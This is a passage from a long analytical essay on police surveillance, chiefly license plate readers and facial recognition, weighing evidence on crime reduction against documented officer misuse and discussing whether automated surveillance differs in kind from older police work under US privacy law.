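Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank, argued in 2019 that predictive AI could reduce intrusion, because police could leave more of the population alone if software accurately directed them to the people most likely to be dangerous. This is a serious argument, since without a good prediction from software, police may rely on a bad one from a tired officer. But the software still needs data about everybody, so any gain in privacy comes from fewer stops and investigations, not from less recording.

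More data also helps less than it seems to. Another billion license plate reads would improve a model of ordinary driving, but wouldn't add any examples of terrorist attacks for it to learn from.

Better models are a stronger reply to Jonas and Harper, who were writing about software that learned each task from examples of that task. A modern language model has general knowledge, so it could recognise a written plan for a bombing without having seen thousands of similar plans, much as a person could. That helps when the records contain direct evidence of a crime, but a list of plate reads usually doesn't. Also, if there are only a handful of real cases, police can't reliably measure how many the model would miss.

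Pattern searches work best for common offences where police or companies quickly find out whether a flag was right and a mistake does little harm.

| Offence | Examples to learn from | Likely cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Thousands of known cases a year | A blocked payment and a call from the bank |
| Smuggling by road | Past seizures, but only from cars that officers chose to search | A roadside search, and sometimes an arrest |
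| Terrorist attacks | Very few, and each one different | A long investigation, or a place on a watchlist |

Smuggling falls in between, because officers make enough seizures to train a model and a search soon shows whether a flag was right, but they only find drugs in the cars they stop. If they mostly stop rental cars on back roads, the model will associate smuggling with rental cars on back roads, and nobody will discover how many smugglers use their own cars on the motorway. Agencies could test for this by also searching a random sample of cars, but they would have to stop even more people without suspicion.

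Some patterns are almost proof on their own. If cameras 100 miles apart read the same plate ten minutes apart, two cars are almost certainly using one number, and at least one of the plates is probably a copy. Police don't need a trained model or a theory about how criminals behave to find this pattern. The main innocent explanation is a misread, which an officer can rule out by looking at the two pictures.

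## What the systems achieve, and what harm they have done

Researchers have studied car theft more than any other crime that plate readers might reduce. Plate readers are well suited to finding stolen cars, and police seldom catch car thieves in other ways. In 2023 American police cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest, the lowest rate for any offence in the FBI's data.

### Car theft and other crime

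The early experiments tested license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In Mesa, Arizona, a four-officer squad patrolled randomly chosen roads in crime hot spots over 15 two-week periods, using the readers on some routes and checking plates by hand on others. *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2011) reports that with the readers the squad checked 8 to 10 times as many plates and got nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles. Hits probably rose less than checks because officers working by hand picked the cars that looked suspicious. The readers led to more recoveries and arrests, but car theft didn't fall.

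In northern Virginia, researchers sent patrols with license plate readers to a random 15 of 30 crime hot spots and found no detectable effect on car theft or overall crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in criminal justice, rates plate readers "Ineffective" based on this kind of evidence. The rating is fair for a few patrol cars that visit a street briefly, but it has little bearing on fixed cameras that monitor a road all day.

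Later studies have weaker designs. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, discusses three of them.

| Study | What police did | Encouraging result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, 2017 | Set up roadblocks with plate readers | Violent crime fell | After an adjustment for the seasons, violent crime rose |
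| Charlotte, 2019 | Installed a large network of fixed cameras | Police solved more car thefts and robberies where cameras were densest | The gain was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers accounted for differences between cases |
| Atlantic City, 2025 | Expanded their camera network | Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell | Another crime-fighting programme began in the same month |

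The best evidence so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. They used installation records from Flock Safety to find out when 216 agencies switched on their first fixed camera, then compared monthly crime figures at those agencies with figures at agencies that had none. Their article in City Journal puts the comparison group at about 1,800 agencies, while the Reason Foundation puts it at 3,108. Flock says it didn't pay for the study or influence the results.

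In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies, and other property crime didn't fall as much. The share of car thefts that police solved rose by about 16%. Police didn't recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they typically recovered cars about six hours sooner.

Suppose a town has 1,000 car thefts a year and its police solve them at the national rate. The cameras would prevent about 110 thefts. Police would solve about 85 of the remaining 890, compared with 82 of 1,000 without the cameras. Nearly all the benefit would therefore come from preventing thefts rather than from extra arrests.

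The 11% may be too high. The share of thefts solved had started to rise a few months before the cameras were switched on, which Mourtgos and Adams attribute to departments buying cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. That push could also have prevented some thefts. The steadier figures for other property crime don't rule this out, because a campaign against car theft wouldn't necessarily reduce burglary. Some thieves may also have started stealing in neighboring towns instead, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are.

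### Live alerts and stored reads

Alerts for wanted plates work without storing scans that match nothing, so evidence that alerts work doesn't support keeping everyone's scans. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019), which advised a maker of police equipment, lists finding wanted plates in real time and investigating past events as separate benefits, but most studies don't separate them.

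The Mesa trial mainly tested alerts, which clearly helped officers find stolen cars. Mourtgos and Adams suggest why fixed cameras don't raise the overall recovery rate. The owner has to notice and report the theft, the police have to put the plate on a hot list, the car has to pass a working camera with its plate readable, and an officer has to be free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up abandoned or crashed, or their owners find them. Oakland has switched off its stolen-car alerts for lack of officers, so it presumably gets very little of this benefit.

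The 11% fall in thefts could have come from either function. A thief might worry about being caught at the next camera, or about detectives tracing the car's route a week later. If the first worry explains the fall, a city could delete non-hits within minutes and still have fewer thefts.

The case for stored plate reads rests mostly on individual investigations, like the Oakland robbery in which the robbers had switched plates. These cases are convincing, but the effect is hard to find in the statistics. Charlotte's gains disappeared under closer analysis, and in Atlantic City police solved more shootings, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. San Diego's figure of 294 cases from more than 140,000 searches doesn't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway. Still, stored reads could be decisive in a few murder cases a year without noticeably changing a city's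 clearance rate, and most people would consider that worth something.

### The share of crime that vendors say they solve

In 2024 Flock claimed that police solve 10% of reported crime in the United States with its technology. Flock employees wrote the study behind the claim, and two outside academics were credited with overseeing it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later told reporters that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

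The claim is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's figures. Police cleared about 37% of violent crimes and 12% of property crimes in 2022, or roughly one in six overall. If Flock's cameras had helped solve one in ten reported crimes, they would have been involved in about 60% of all serious crimes solved, even though many towns don't have them.

Flock now says it helped support more than a million criminal investigations in a year. That may well be true, but "support" could mean that a detective ran a search and found nothing useful. Even when a search helps, the detective might have found the same suspect through a witness or a shop's camera. Mourtgos and Adams add that Flock's comparisons between cities reflect which cities have crime problems as much as what the cameras do.

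### Facial recognition

Much less research exists on whether facial recognition reduces crime. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, using differences in when their police adopted it. Homicide and other serious violence fell more in cities that had it, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. But adoption dates are a poor measure of how often detectives used the software, and early versions were far worse than today's. Police departments that buy facial recognition also tend to buy other new equipment, so something other than the software may have caused the difference.

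London's Metropolitan Police made 1,500 arrests using live facial recognition between January and mid-October 2026. Without the cameras, some of those people would have avoided arrest for months or years, while others would soon have been caught anyway, for example at a traffic stop. The force also says crime fell in Croydon during its trial of fixed cameras, but a before-and-after comparison in one town can't show why. No randomised trial has settled whether the cameras reduce crime, although the police could run one fairly easily by randomly choosing which of several similar town centres to scan each day.

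### Officers tracking people they know

In *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, Lum, Koper and colleagues judge plate readers by their effect on public confidence as well as public safety. Since the summer of 2026, the biggest threat to that confidence has been officers using the readers for private purposes.

In August 2026 The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* identified at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using camera systems without authorisation. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 cases, and competitors' products in the rest.

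The police chief of a town near Jefferson, Georgia, looked up the license plates of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely, who lives in Jefferson, couldn't understand how he always knew where she had been. She checked her walls for hidden cameras and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for trackers. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence, and she didn't feel safe asking for the search records because the chief's department held them. State agents eventually arrested him, and he died before a trial.

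Other officers are accused of searching far more often. Prosecutors charged five Indianapolis officers in September 2026. One appeared to have searched for three people's cars 3,759 times in ten months, or about 12 times a day. Another allegedly turned up at a woman's gym within an hour of her at least nine times, according to Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). A Kentucky officer is accused of searching for one woman more than 2,000 times, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly made more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

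The Institute for Justice also lists searches that officers ran for other people. San Jose fired an officer who allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, and police in Charlotte arrested an officer over a search for an undercover investigator's car, made at a drug suspect's request. The Marshall Project (2026) describes a much milder case, in which a San Francisco officer was under investigation for using the system to look for his wife's stolen car.

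Police misused databases long before they had plate readers. In Minnesota, a 2013 state audit found that over half of the 11,000 people with access to police databases had made queries that showed signs of misuse, as Mourtgos and Adams note in City Journal. About 100 officers had looked up one former colleague's driving licence record a total of more than 400 times. An officer who looks up an ex-girlfriend's licence record gets her address, which he usually knows already. With plate reads, he can also learn that she is at a restaurant across town and whose car arrived just after hers.

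### Searches with no useful reason

Police departments are supposed to catch misuse by reading the search log and the reasons officers gave. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv" for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

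Most of these searches were probably legitimate ones by busy officers who don't like filling in forms, but a supervisor can't distinguish them from the others. An officer can also give a plausible reason that is false. A Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic had logged his searches as "welfare" checks. He admitted the searches, according to the criminal complaint, but has pleaded not guilty. A Milwaukee detective who investigated a colleague's misuse was later charged over his own searches, which he had logged as "test" or "training".

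### Immigration enforcement and protests

Many cities promised residents that their cameras wouldn't help to enforce immigration law. The Institute for Justice found that this promise often failed:

- In Kettering, Ohio, police used the system for 184 immigration-related searches in January 2026, although the chief had said this wouldn't happen.
- In Shaker Heights, Ohio, outside agencies ran immigration searches on the city's cameras for months, against its policy.
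- In Sparks, Nevada, police received "immigration violation" alerts from ICE's hot list, also against policy.

A 2025 state audit in Illinois found that agencies' Flock data had reached ICE agents, though sharing it in this way is illegal there. Whether the searches themselves were harmful depends partly on one's view of immigration enforcement, and the logs rarely record what happened to the driver. But the cities had told residents something untrue. Denver switched to a vendor without nationwide search because of concerns about federal access.

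EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF found that hundreds of the searches concerned protests, including the "No Kings" marches against President Trump. Tulsa police logged at least 38 of these. Three agencies searched for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group. More than 80 agencies searched using stereotyped terms for Romani people, including slurs, often without naming a suspected crime, according to EFF's review of the year.

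EFF counted hundreds of searches in which an officer mentioned a protest, which is fewer than one in 12,000 of the 12 million total. Some of these probably concerned real crimes, such as an assault at a march. But the count may have missed other protest-related searches, because in many entries officers wrote only "investigation".

### The Texas abortion search

On 9 May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. Abortion is almost always illegal in Texas, but the search also covered cameras in states where it is legal, including Washington and Illinois, as Josh Marcus reported in The Independent. The sheriff, Adam King, said her family was "worried that she was going to bleed to death" and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock defended this account and called news reports misleading.

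But EFF reports, from records it later obtained, that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", collected evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors about charging the woman. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, adds that the investigation began two weeks after the abortion, which makes an urgent fear of bleeding hard to believe. The sheriff may also have been concerned for her safety, but 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* concludes from the court records that he and Flock hadn't told the public the whole story.

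This differs from the stalking cases because the officer was doing his job. A ban on personal use wouldn't have prevented the search, and he could easily have supplied a case number. The same is true of a 2025 case in Brown County, Wisconsin, that the Reason Foundation describes. Deputies had good grounds to look for a driver with an outstanding warrant, but the search also revealed his trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. They cited those lawful trips as a reason to search his car for drugs.

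### How common misuse is

By late September 2026 the Post had raised its count to at least 100 police employees. The Institute for Justice's list grew from 170 incidents in August to 279 by December, though it also includes misreads and wrongful stops. Flock says it has 140,000 active users, so 100 offenders would be about one in 1,400. David Ulevitch, a Flock investor, called an earlier count of about 40 "infinitesimally small".

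Police departments don't catch most officers who misuse license plate readers. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* analysed dozens of stalking cases, only a few of which first came to light through internal investigations. Most emerged because the victim suspected something and went to the police, so an officer who watches someone without mentioning it is unlikely to be caught this way. About three-quarters of agencies hadn't turned on Flock's automatic check for suspicious searches by August 2026, and when California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020, none had ever audited a search.

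The counts are therefore a minimum, and their growth doesn't mean that misuse is growing. Several officers on the list were suspended only after a reporter asked about their searches. Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in August (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*), although it has only about 3% of the country's population. Georgia's officers may be no more likely than others to misuse plate readers. Such misuse is a specific crime in Georgia, so an offence that leads to an arrest there might end in a quiet resignation elsewhere.

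The number of searches isn't a good denominator for the rate of misuse either. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that police searched San Jose's database about 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025. A few hundred improper searches would be a tiny share of that total, but they are enough to follow one woman for a year. An outside auditor could estimate the true rate by tracing the searches of a random sample of officers back to case files, but only where officers record a case number.

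### Whether people change what they do

The Post found that some women who learned an officer was tracking them began driving relatives' cars, and that one didn't leave her house for a week. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when ordinary drivers avoid a clinic, a mosque or a protest because a camera might record them, and this is much harder to detect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) states that mass surveillance has such effects, but its comparison of six surveillance systems doesn't measure them.

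Most of the evidence comes from the internet. Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Visits fell by roughly 20%. The study measured real behaviour by people who didn't know they were being studied, and reading an encyclopaedia is legal. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before the revelations. Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which reduces that problem but can't remove it.

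Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made participants less willing to comment if they thought most others disagreed with them, especially if they considered the surveillance justified. However, participants only said what they would do, and a reminder on a screen is more noticeable than a camera on a pole.

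In a 2019 survey of Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using live facial recognition. That would be a large effect if they meant it. Crowds still attend the Notting Hill Carnival, where police now scan faces, so many of those respondents probably didn't mean it or have got used to the cameras. Nobody has used phone location data or clinic attendance to test whether people change where they go when plate readers are installed nearby.

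### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest study of surveillance and protest, *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023), combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. It found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Police bought the technology where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it could mislead. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in a downpour, and local officials can't control the weather. Good weather was followed by a smaller increase in unrest in areas where police had bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas where they had bought little.

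This suggests that the technology suppresses protest, although the evidence is indirect. Areas that bought more facial recognition may also have hired more police, and the researchers could only partly account for such differences. News reports also miss many protests, perhaps most often where the authorities have the tightest control. The result doesn't show whether fear kept people at home or police had already detained the organisers. Fear of a camera depends on what the police are likely to do next, so the size of the effect can't be applied to a city where protesting is legal.

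### What researchers have measured well

The best-measured benefit is a fall in car theft, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one working paper. Trials also show that plate readers find more stolen cars than officers can by hand. The main argument for keeping everyone's plate reads is that police solve some serious crimes only because they have them, but how many is still largely unknown.

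Stalking by officers is very well documented because the logs of the searches they made to follow someone are also evidence against them. The logs also prove that immigration and protest searches happened, but how often is unknown. The harm that affects the most people may be that they change where they go because of the surveillance, but the logs don't record this, so the number affected is also unknown.

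## Is the difference one of degree or of kind?

Detectives caught murderers, and some officers stalked former partners, long before police had plate readers. A defender of plate readers can accept all the evidence of their benefits and abuses and still argue that they only make old police work faster. If so, the existing rules for police records may need little more than better enforcement. A critic who calls plate readers something new has to explain what "new" means, and there are at least three possible answers.

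One argument for a difference in kind is that police can now do something that used to be impossible. Strictly speaking, this is hard to defend, because enough officers with notebooks could have recorded every car in Oakland. The argument is much more plausible if "impossible" means impossible in practice, since no police force ever had a file that could show which cars drove to the border and back within a day.

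Another argument for a difference in kind is that surveillance now records people before anyone suspects them, whereas police traditionally opened a file after suspicion arose. But phone companies kept billing records for decades whether or not a customer was under suspicion, so this alone can't make AI surveillance different in kind.

The last possibility is that a condition on which the old rules relied has disappeared. Postage once limited how much junk mail anyone sent, so nobody needed strict laws against it. An email is in a sense only a very cheap letter, but the price of a stamp was what had kept people's letterboxes from filling up. On this view, a large enough difference of degree can have the same effect as a difference in kind. The argument for treating modern surveillance as new relies mainly on this idea:

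1. People's privacy in public places and in official files rested largely on the effort of watching and searching.
2. Automated recognition and analysis remove most of that effort, for whole populations at once.
3. Officials can therefore do things that no filing system allowed.
4. Rules written for records are inadequate after such a change, because they left much of the work of limiting police to effort.

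### What it costs to follow a car

The claim about effort extends practical obscurity from files to people's movements in public. In a 2012 US Supreme Court case in which investigators had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

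An FBI agent cost an estimated $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following someone secretly takes about five agents, so that one is ready whichever way the target turns. With a radio beeper on the target's car, two agents in one vehicle can follow the signal. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and its service fee is $40 a month.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
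|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Two agents following a beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company's location data, dearest of three companies | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone company's location data, cheapest of three companies | $30 | $0.04 |

The tracker is 770 times cheaper than the five cars. This exaggerates the saving a little, because Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. Somebody has to read a tracker's log, whereas an agent who has followed a car already knows where it went. If an agent spent an hour a day reading the log, the tracker would still be more than 110 times cheaper.

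When the court ruled, the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani point out that following that many people in person would have taken 15,000 agents at any one time. The FBI had only 13,785, and round-the-clock coverage by agents working 50-hour weeks would have taken about 50,000.

All these methods begin with a suspect, whereas plate readers record every passing vehicle, so their cost per person is far lower. If a camera cost $3,000 a year, an illustrative figure, Oakland's 290 cameras would cost $870,000 a year, or about five cents a month for each vehicle they detect. Five cents buys a few dozen sightings, not a continuous track, but nobody has to choose the vehicle in advance.

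### From watching to listening

Recording where people go is different from learning what they say. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) calls the first surveillance and the second spying. A private detective hired for surveillance would report where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy would hide a microphone and report the conversations.

Phones and cheap storage made mass surveillance possible some time ago. Schneier argues that mass spying remained impractical because a person still had to listen to the recordings and interpret them. Language models can now summarise conversations and sort millions of them by topic. An agency could use them to find out who has discussed a subject in the past month, or whether anyone told a suspect to do what the suspect did. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* describes the same change in telephone tapping,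 which once needed one listener per call.

Schneier gives no prices, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that:

- a city has a million people, who each account for ten minutes of phone calls a day
- a human listener costs $50 an hour, like the FBI agent
- software transcribes an hour of speech for 20 cents
- an hour of speech comes to 12,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and a model reads a million tokens for $1

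The calls total about 61 million hours a year. Listening to them would take 23,000 full-time staff and cost $3 billion. The software would cost about 21 cents an hour, or $13 million in all. The prices are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend much on them, since software would still be ten times cheaper than a person at $5 an hour.

This estimate means that cost no longer rules out mass spying, but it doesn't show what any government actually does. American police generally need a warrant to listen to a call, and Schneier's essay is a prediction, not evidence that mass spying has begun. The models also make mistakes, as he acknowledges.

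### What changed in Los Angeles

Cheap tools don't necessarily change how police work. The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years with the Los Angeles Police Department to find out whether they had changed its work. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) draws on interviews and observations with 75 people, 31 of whom she interviewed more than once. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter and sat with analysts as they answered detectives' questions. Some divisions adopted the new systems while she was there, so she could compare their work before and after.

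Brayne found five changes. She classed some as amplification, meaning more of what police already did, and others as transformation.

| Change | Example | Brayne's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people's risk | Five points for a violent criminal history, one for each contact with police | Mostly amplification |
| Predicting where crime will happen | Maps with small boxes where officers should spend spare time | Mostly amplification |
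| Sending automatic alerts | A message to an officer's phone when a warrant is issued in a chosen area | Some of each |
| Including people who have had no contact with police | Plate reads, and a suspect's relatives and colleagues | Transformation |
| Joining data from outside the police | Foreclosures, toll passes and utility bills | Transformation |

The plate readers helped solve at least one murder. Someone had left a body in a remote place near a tourist attraction, and a camera there had recorded the plates of three cars around that time, one from Utah, one from New Mexico and one from Compton, near Los Angeles. Detectives guessed that the local car was the most likely to be involved, found that its registered owner belonged to a gang at war with the victim's, and got a search warrant. They could not have started with a criminal record, because they had no name to look up.

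Brayne's two classes don't correspond to more and less harm. Each time an officer stopped someone, that person's risk score rose by a point, which made another stop more likely. Someone stopped repeatedly in this way might reasonably mind it more than having their license plate number in a database. One detective, who told Brayne that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," also thought it suspicious if other officers had often looked up a person's name.

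Brayne ranked the changes by judgement rather than measurement. She chose Los Angeles because its police department was ahead of most others, and she finished her study before language models could read case files. Still, the two changes she considered most fundamental were collecting data on people not suspected of a crime and combining data from separate sources, neither of which was done with traditional files on anything like this scale.

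### "Anyone could have seen the car"

The claim that the effort of tracking people protected their privacy in public assumes that they had privacy there in the first place. A licence plate exists so that police can identify a car, and drivers display it to everyone on the road. In the law journal article *The New McCarthyism*, Noffsinger argues that drivers therefore can't expect privacy in what licence plate cameras record. He also argues that if each sighting is lawful, the whole collection is too, just as adding even numbers never produces an odd one.

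He is right about each sighting, but Ana's Thursdays at the clinic showed that a pattern may become visible only when the sightings are combined. Drivers accept that any stranger they pass might notice their car, but that doesn't mean they accept one stranger watching at every junction and putting together what they saw.

Police officers also seem to feel that constant tracking is different from being seen in public. Every Los Angeles patrol car had a device that could report its position every five seconds. When Brayne did her fieldwork, the devices were switched off because the officers' union had objected, even though patrol cars are already highly visible in public.

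### Someone still has to act

Even with automation, officers must respond to alerts, and Brayne found that people still did much of the work of combining and interpreting data. If human attention remains scarce, perhaps most people are as safe as they ever were.

Limited police attention protects most people from being stopped or questioned. It protects them much less from being found, because software now does the searching and officers need to review only the results. In the example of the million callers, if the model flagged one hour of speech in every 1,000, checking those hours would take 23 listeners instead of 23,000. Most of the flagged callers would probably be innocent, but a shortage of listeners would no longer keep the other calls from being screened.

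A Los Angeles captain gave Brayne a more ordinary example. A detective investigating robberies of medical marijuana clinics could set up an alert for any similar report in the city, along with a description of the suspect. "I like throwing the net out there," the captain said, because the alert could run while he did other things.

### The Stasi had paper

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched a whole society without AI. That seems to refute the claim that AI lets officials do things no filing system allowed.

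Historians usually estimate that Stasi officers and informers together made up less than 2% of East Germany's population in 1989. The same share of the United States today would be nearly six million people, several times the number of police officers. In Malwarebytes' *In conversation*, Schneier gives a much higher figure, saying that something like 10% of East Germans spied on the rest.

The Stasi shows that a state can terrify people with paper files. Its informers also learned things that no plate reader can record, such as what someone said about the government over dinner. But the Stasi had to recruit, pay and manage these informers, any of whom might refuse, lie or talk. Its files could hold a great deal about the people it chose to watch, but they could not have shown everyone who passed a particular church on a particular morning unless somebody had been there writing down names.

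The comparison with the Stasi counts against the idea that mass surveillance is new, but supports the claim that it now takes less effort. A government that wanted surveillance like the Stasi's would once have needed the cooperation of a noticeable part of the population, but now needs much less cooperation.

### Can a machine invade anyone's privacy?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, rejected the idea that automated collection needs strict new limits. In a December 2005 newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, he defended large-scale data collection by American intelligence agencies. He argued that machine collection and processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer isn't sentient. He also thought that sifting by computer protects privacy, since it keeps officers from reading most private data.

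Posner thought the rules should apply when a person looks at what a computer has picked out. In another passage, which Young (2006) quotes, he accepted that an officer who wanted to read a conversation the program had selected would be subject to the law on foreign intelligence surveillance.

*Computer Programs Are People, Too*, Samir Chopra's essay in The Nation, describes how a US attorney defended the scanning of millions of emails at Harvard on the grounds that programs had done it. Google made much the same argument about Gmail, and the National Security Agency made it about its own programmes. Schneier writes in *Surveillance by Algorithm* that the agency didn't count data as "collected" until someone looked at it, even if it was already in its database.

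Chopra proposes treating a program as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, which would make an agency responsible for what its software reads. In *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* (Chopra, 2014), he discusses a friend's objection that the law already regards a sniff by a police dog as less intrusive than a search by a person. The comparison is fair for a program that looks for one thing and discards everything else, but not for one that stores what it reads. Unlike a dog's sniff, such a program leaves a record that an officer could search a year later for something else, such as who had antidepressants.

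The ACLU replies that whether observation is invasive doesn't depend on the observer's intelligence. This seems right. Few people would be comfortable with a camera on their bedroom ceiling, even though it can't understand what it records, because someone could watch the recording. How invasive surveillance is depends on what people can later do with the machine's output.

Posner was more cautious in a 2007 ruling on GPS tracking, which Bankston and Soltani quote. He noted that the new technology made "wholesale surveillance" affordable, and he thought it premature to rule out a constitutional question about tracking every vehicle merely because it was an efficient alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers". This comes close to conceding that the cost of surveillance matters whether or not a computer is sentient.

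### Restoring the old balance

A critic can accept nearly everything so far and still deny that anything has changed in kind. The law professor Orin Kerr offers a way to do so in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), a paper about the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Police there may watch suspects in public, but they generally need a warrant to search a home.

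New inventions can help criminals or police. Criminals can plan a robbery by telephone without meeting where an officer might see them, and police can use a torch to see into dark places. Kerr argues that judges restore the old balance by tightening the rules when a tool makes evidence much easier to get and loosening them when it makes evidence much harder to get. He compares judges to drivers who use the accelerator to keep a steady speed over hills.

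Under equilibrium-adjustment theory, courts can respond to AI as they did to earlier technologies, by adjusting legal protections when police power greatly increases. They can do this without deciding whether AI also gives police a new kind of power. Kerr's *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) concludes that the hardest questions of its time were "not very different from those in the past", when judges had to deal with the car.

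Bankston and Soltani turned the theory into a rough test. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, using it should count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. A GPS tracker easily meets the test because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper, but a beeper doesn't, because it is less than three times cheaper than following someone with five cars. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The test can also miss a large drop in cost that happens in steps, because they compare each tool with the previous generation. Three new tools in a row, each nine times cheaper than the last, would cut the cost by a factor of 729 without meeting the test.

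Kerr's theory does weaken the argument, because someone who accepts it can call for stricter rules without claiming that anything is unprecedented. The theory seems sufficient when police follow one suspect's car, because the old balance is known and a court can estimate how far a tracker upsets it.

Kerr's theory is less useful for searches that don't start from a suspect. Before plate readers, police had practically no power to search a whole city's past movements for a pattern. Restoring the old balance could mean banning such searches, allowing them only in murder investigations, or requiring a warrant that names a place and time instead of a person. Kerr concedes that his theory offers a way to think about hard cases but doesn't settle them, and that judges can choose different starting points.

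He also advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rulings are likely to be mistaken. That is sensible for a tool like the torch, but surveillance software changes every few months, and agencies keep building networks and collecting records while the courts wait.

Some uses of surveillance may never reach a court, and judges can't restore a balance if they don't know it has been upset. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's recent book, objects that he overlooks surveillance outside criminal investigations and uses that police tend to hide. The Border Patrol, for example, has tried to keep its travel-pattern programme out of court.

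### Four test cases

Imaginary cases can separate the features that usually come together in a plate-reader network.

Replacing Oakland's 290 cameras with officers and notebooks would take about 977 officers and cost $127 million a year, at the working hours Bankston and Soltani assume. Noffsinger argues that officers working in shifts could do the same job as the cameras. If clerks typed up all the notes, the city would have much the same database as it has now, and the same problem, so AI isn't essential to the harm. But drivers would see the officers, the council would have to find the money, and a thousand people would know about the scheme. And if the notes stayed in boxes, hardly anyone could search them.

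Suppose a single officer remembers every plate she has ever seen. Few people would say that she violates their rights by standing on a corner, even if she can recall years later that Ana drove past. She sees only one place at a time, she can refuse to answer questions, and her memories are lost when she dies. If she could see through 290 cameras and dozens of other agencies could search her memory at once, she would be equivalent to the Oakland system. The difference between the two has no obvious point at which it becomes one of kind. Anyone who writes a rule will have to set a limit, perhaps on the number of cameras or days, and it will look arbitrary to people who fall just outside it.

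A database that nobody ever searches is a harder case. It has led to no wrongful arrests, and in Posner's view it has invaded no one's privacy. Coin Center treats recording, keeping and searching as separate acts that may need different legal answers. That seems sensible, because searching does more harm than keeping. Yet drivers can't know that the database will stay unsearched. Brayne describes such records as files "lying in wait", and a new sheriff or a hacker could open them. Most of the worry would disappear if the city encrypted the data and destroyed every copy of the key, even though the data would still exist. The danger therefore comes from the ability to search the data, even before anyone does so.

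Finally, if a plate reader deletes every non-hit at once, police must decide that they want a car before they can keep any record of it, as the New York patrolman did in 1967. Such a reader differs from the patrolman in degree, though the difference is large. A traditional rule could handle most of it by requiring good grounds for putting a plate on the hot list. Without such a rule, police could add the plate of everyone who attended a protest and track them all from then on.

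## How US courts have treated searches of location databases

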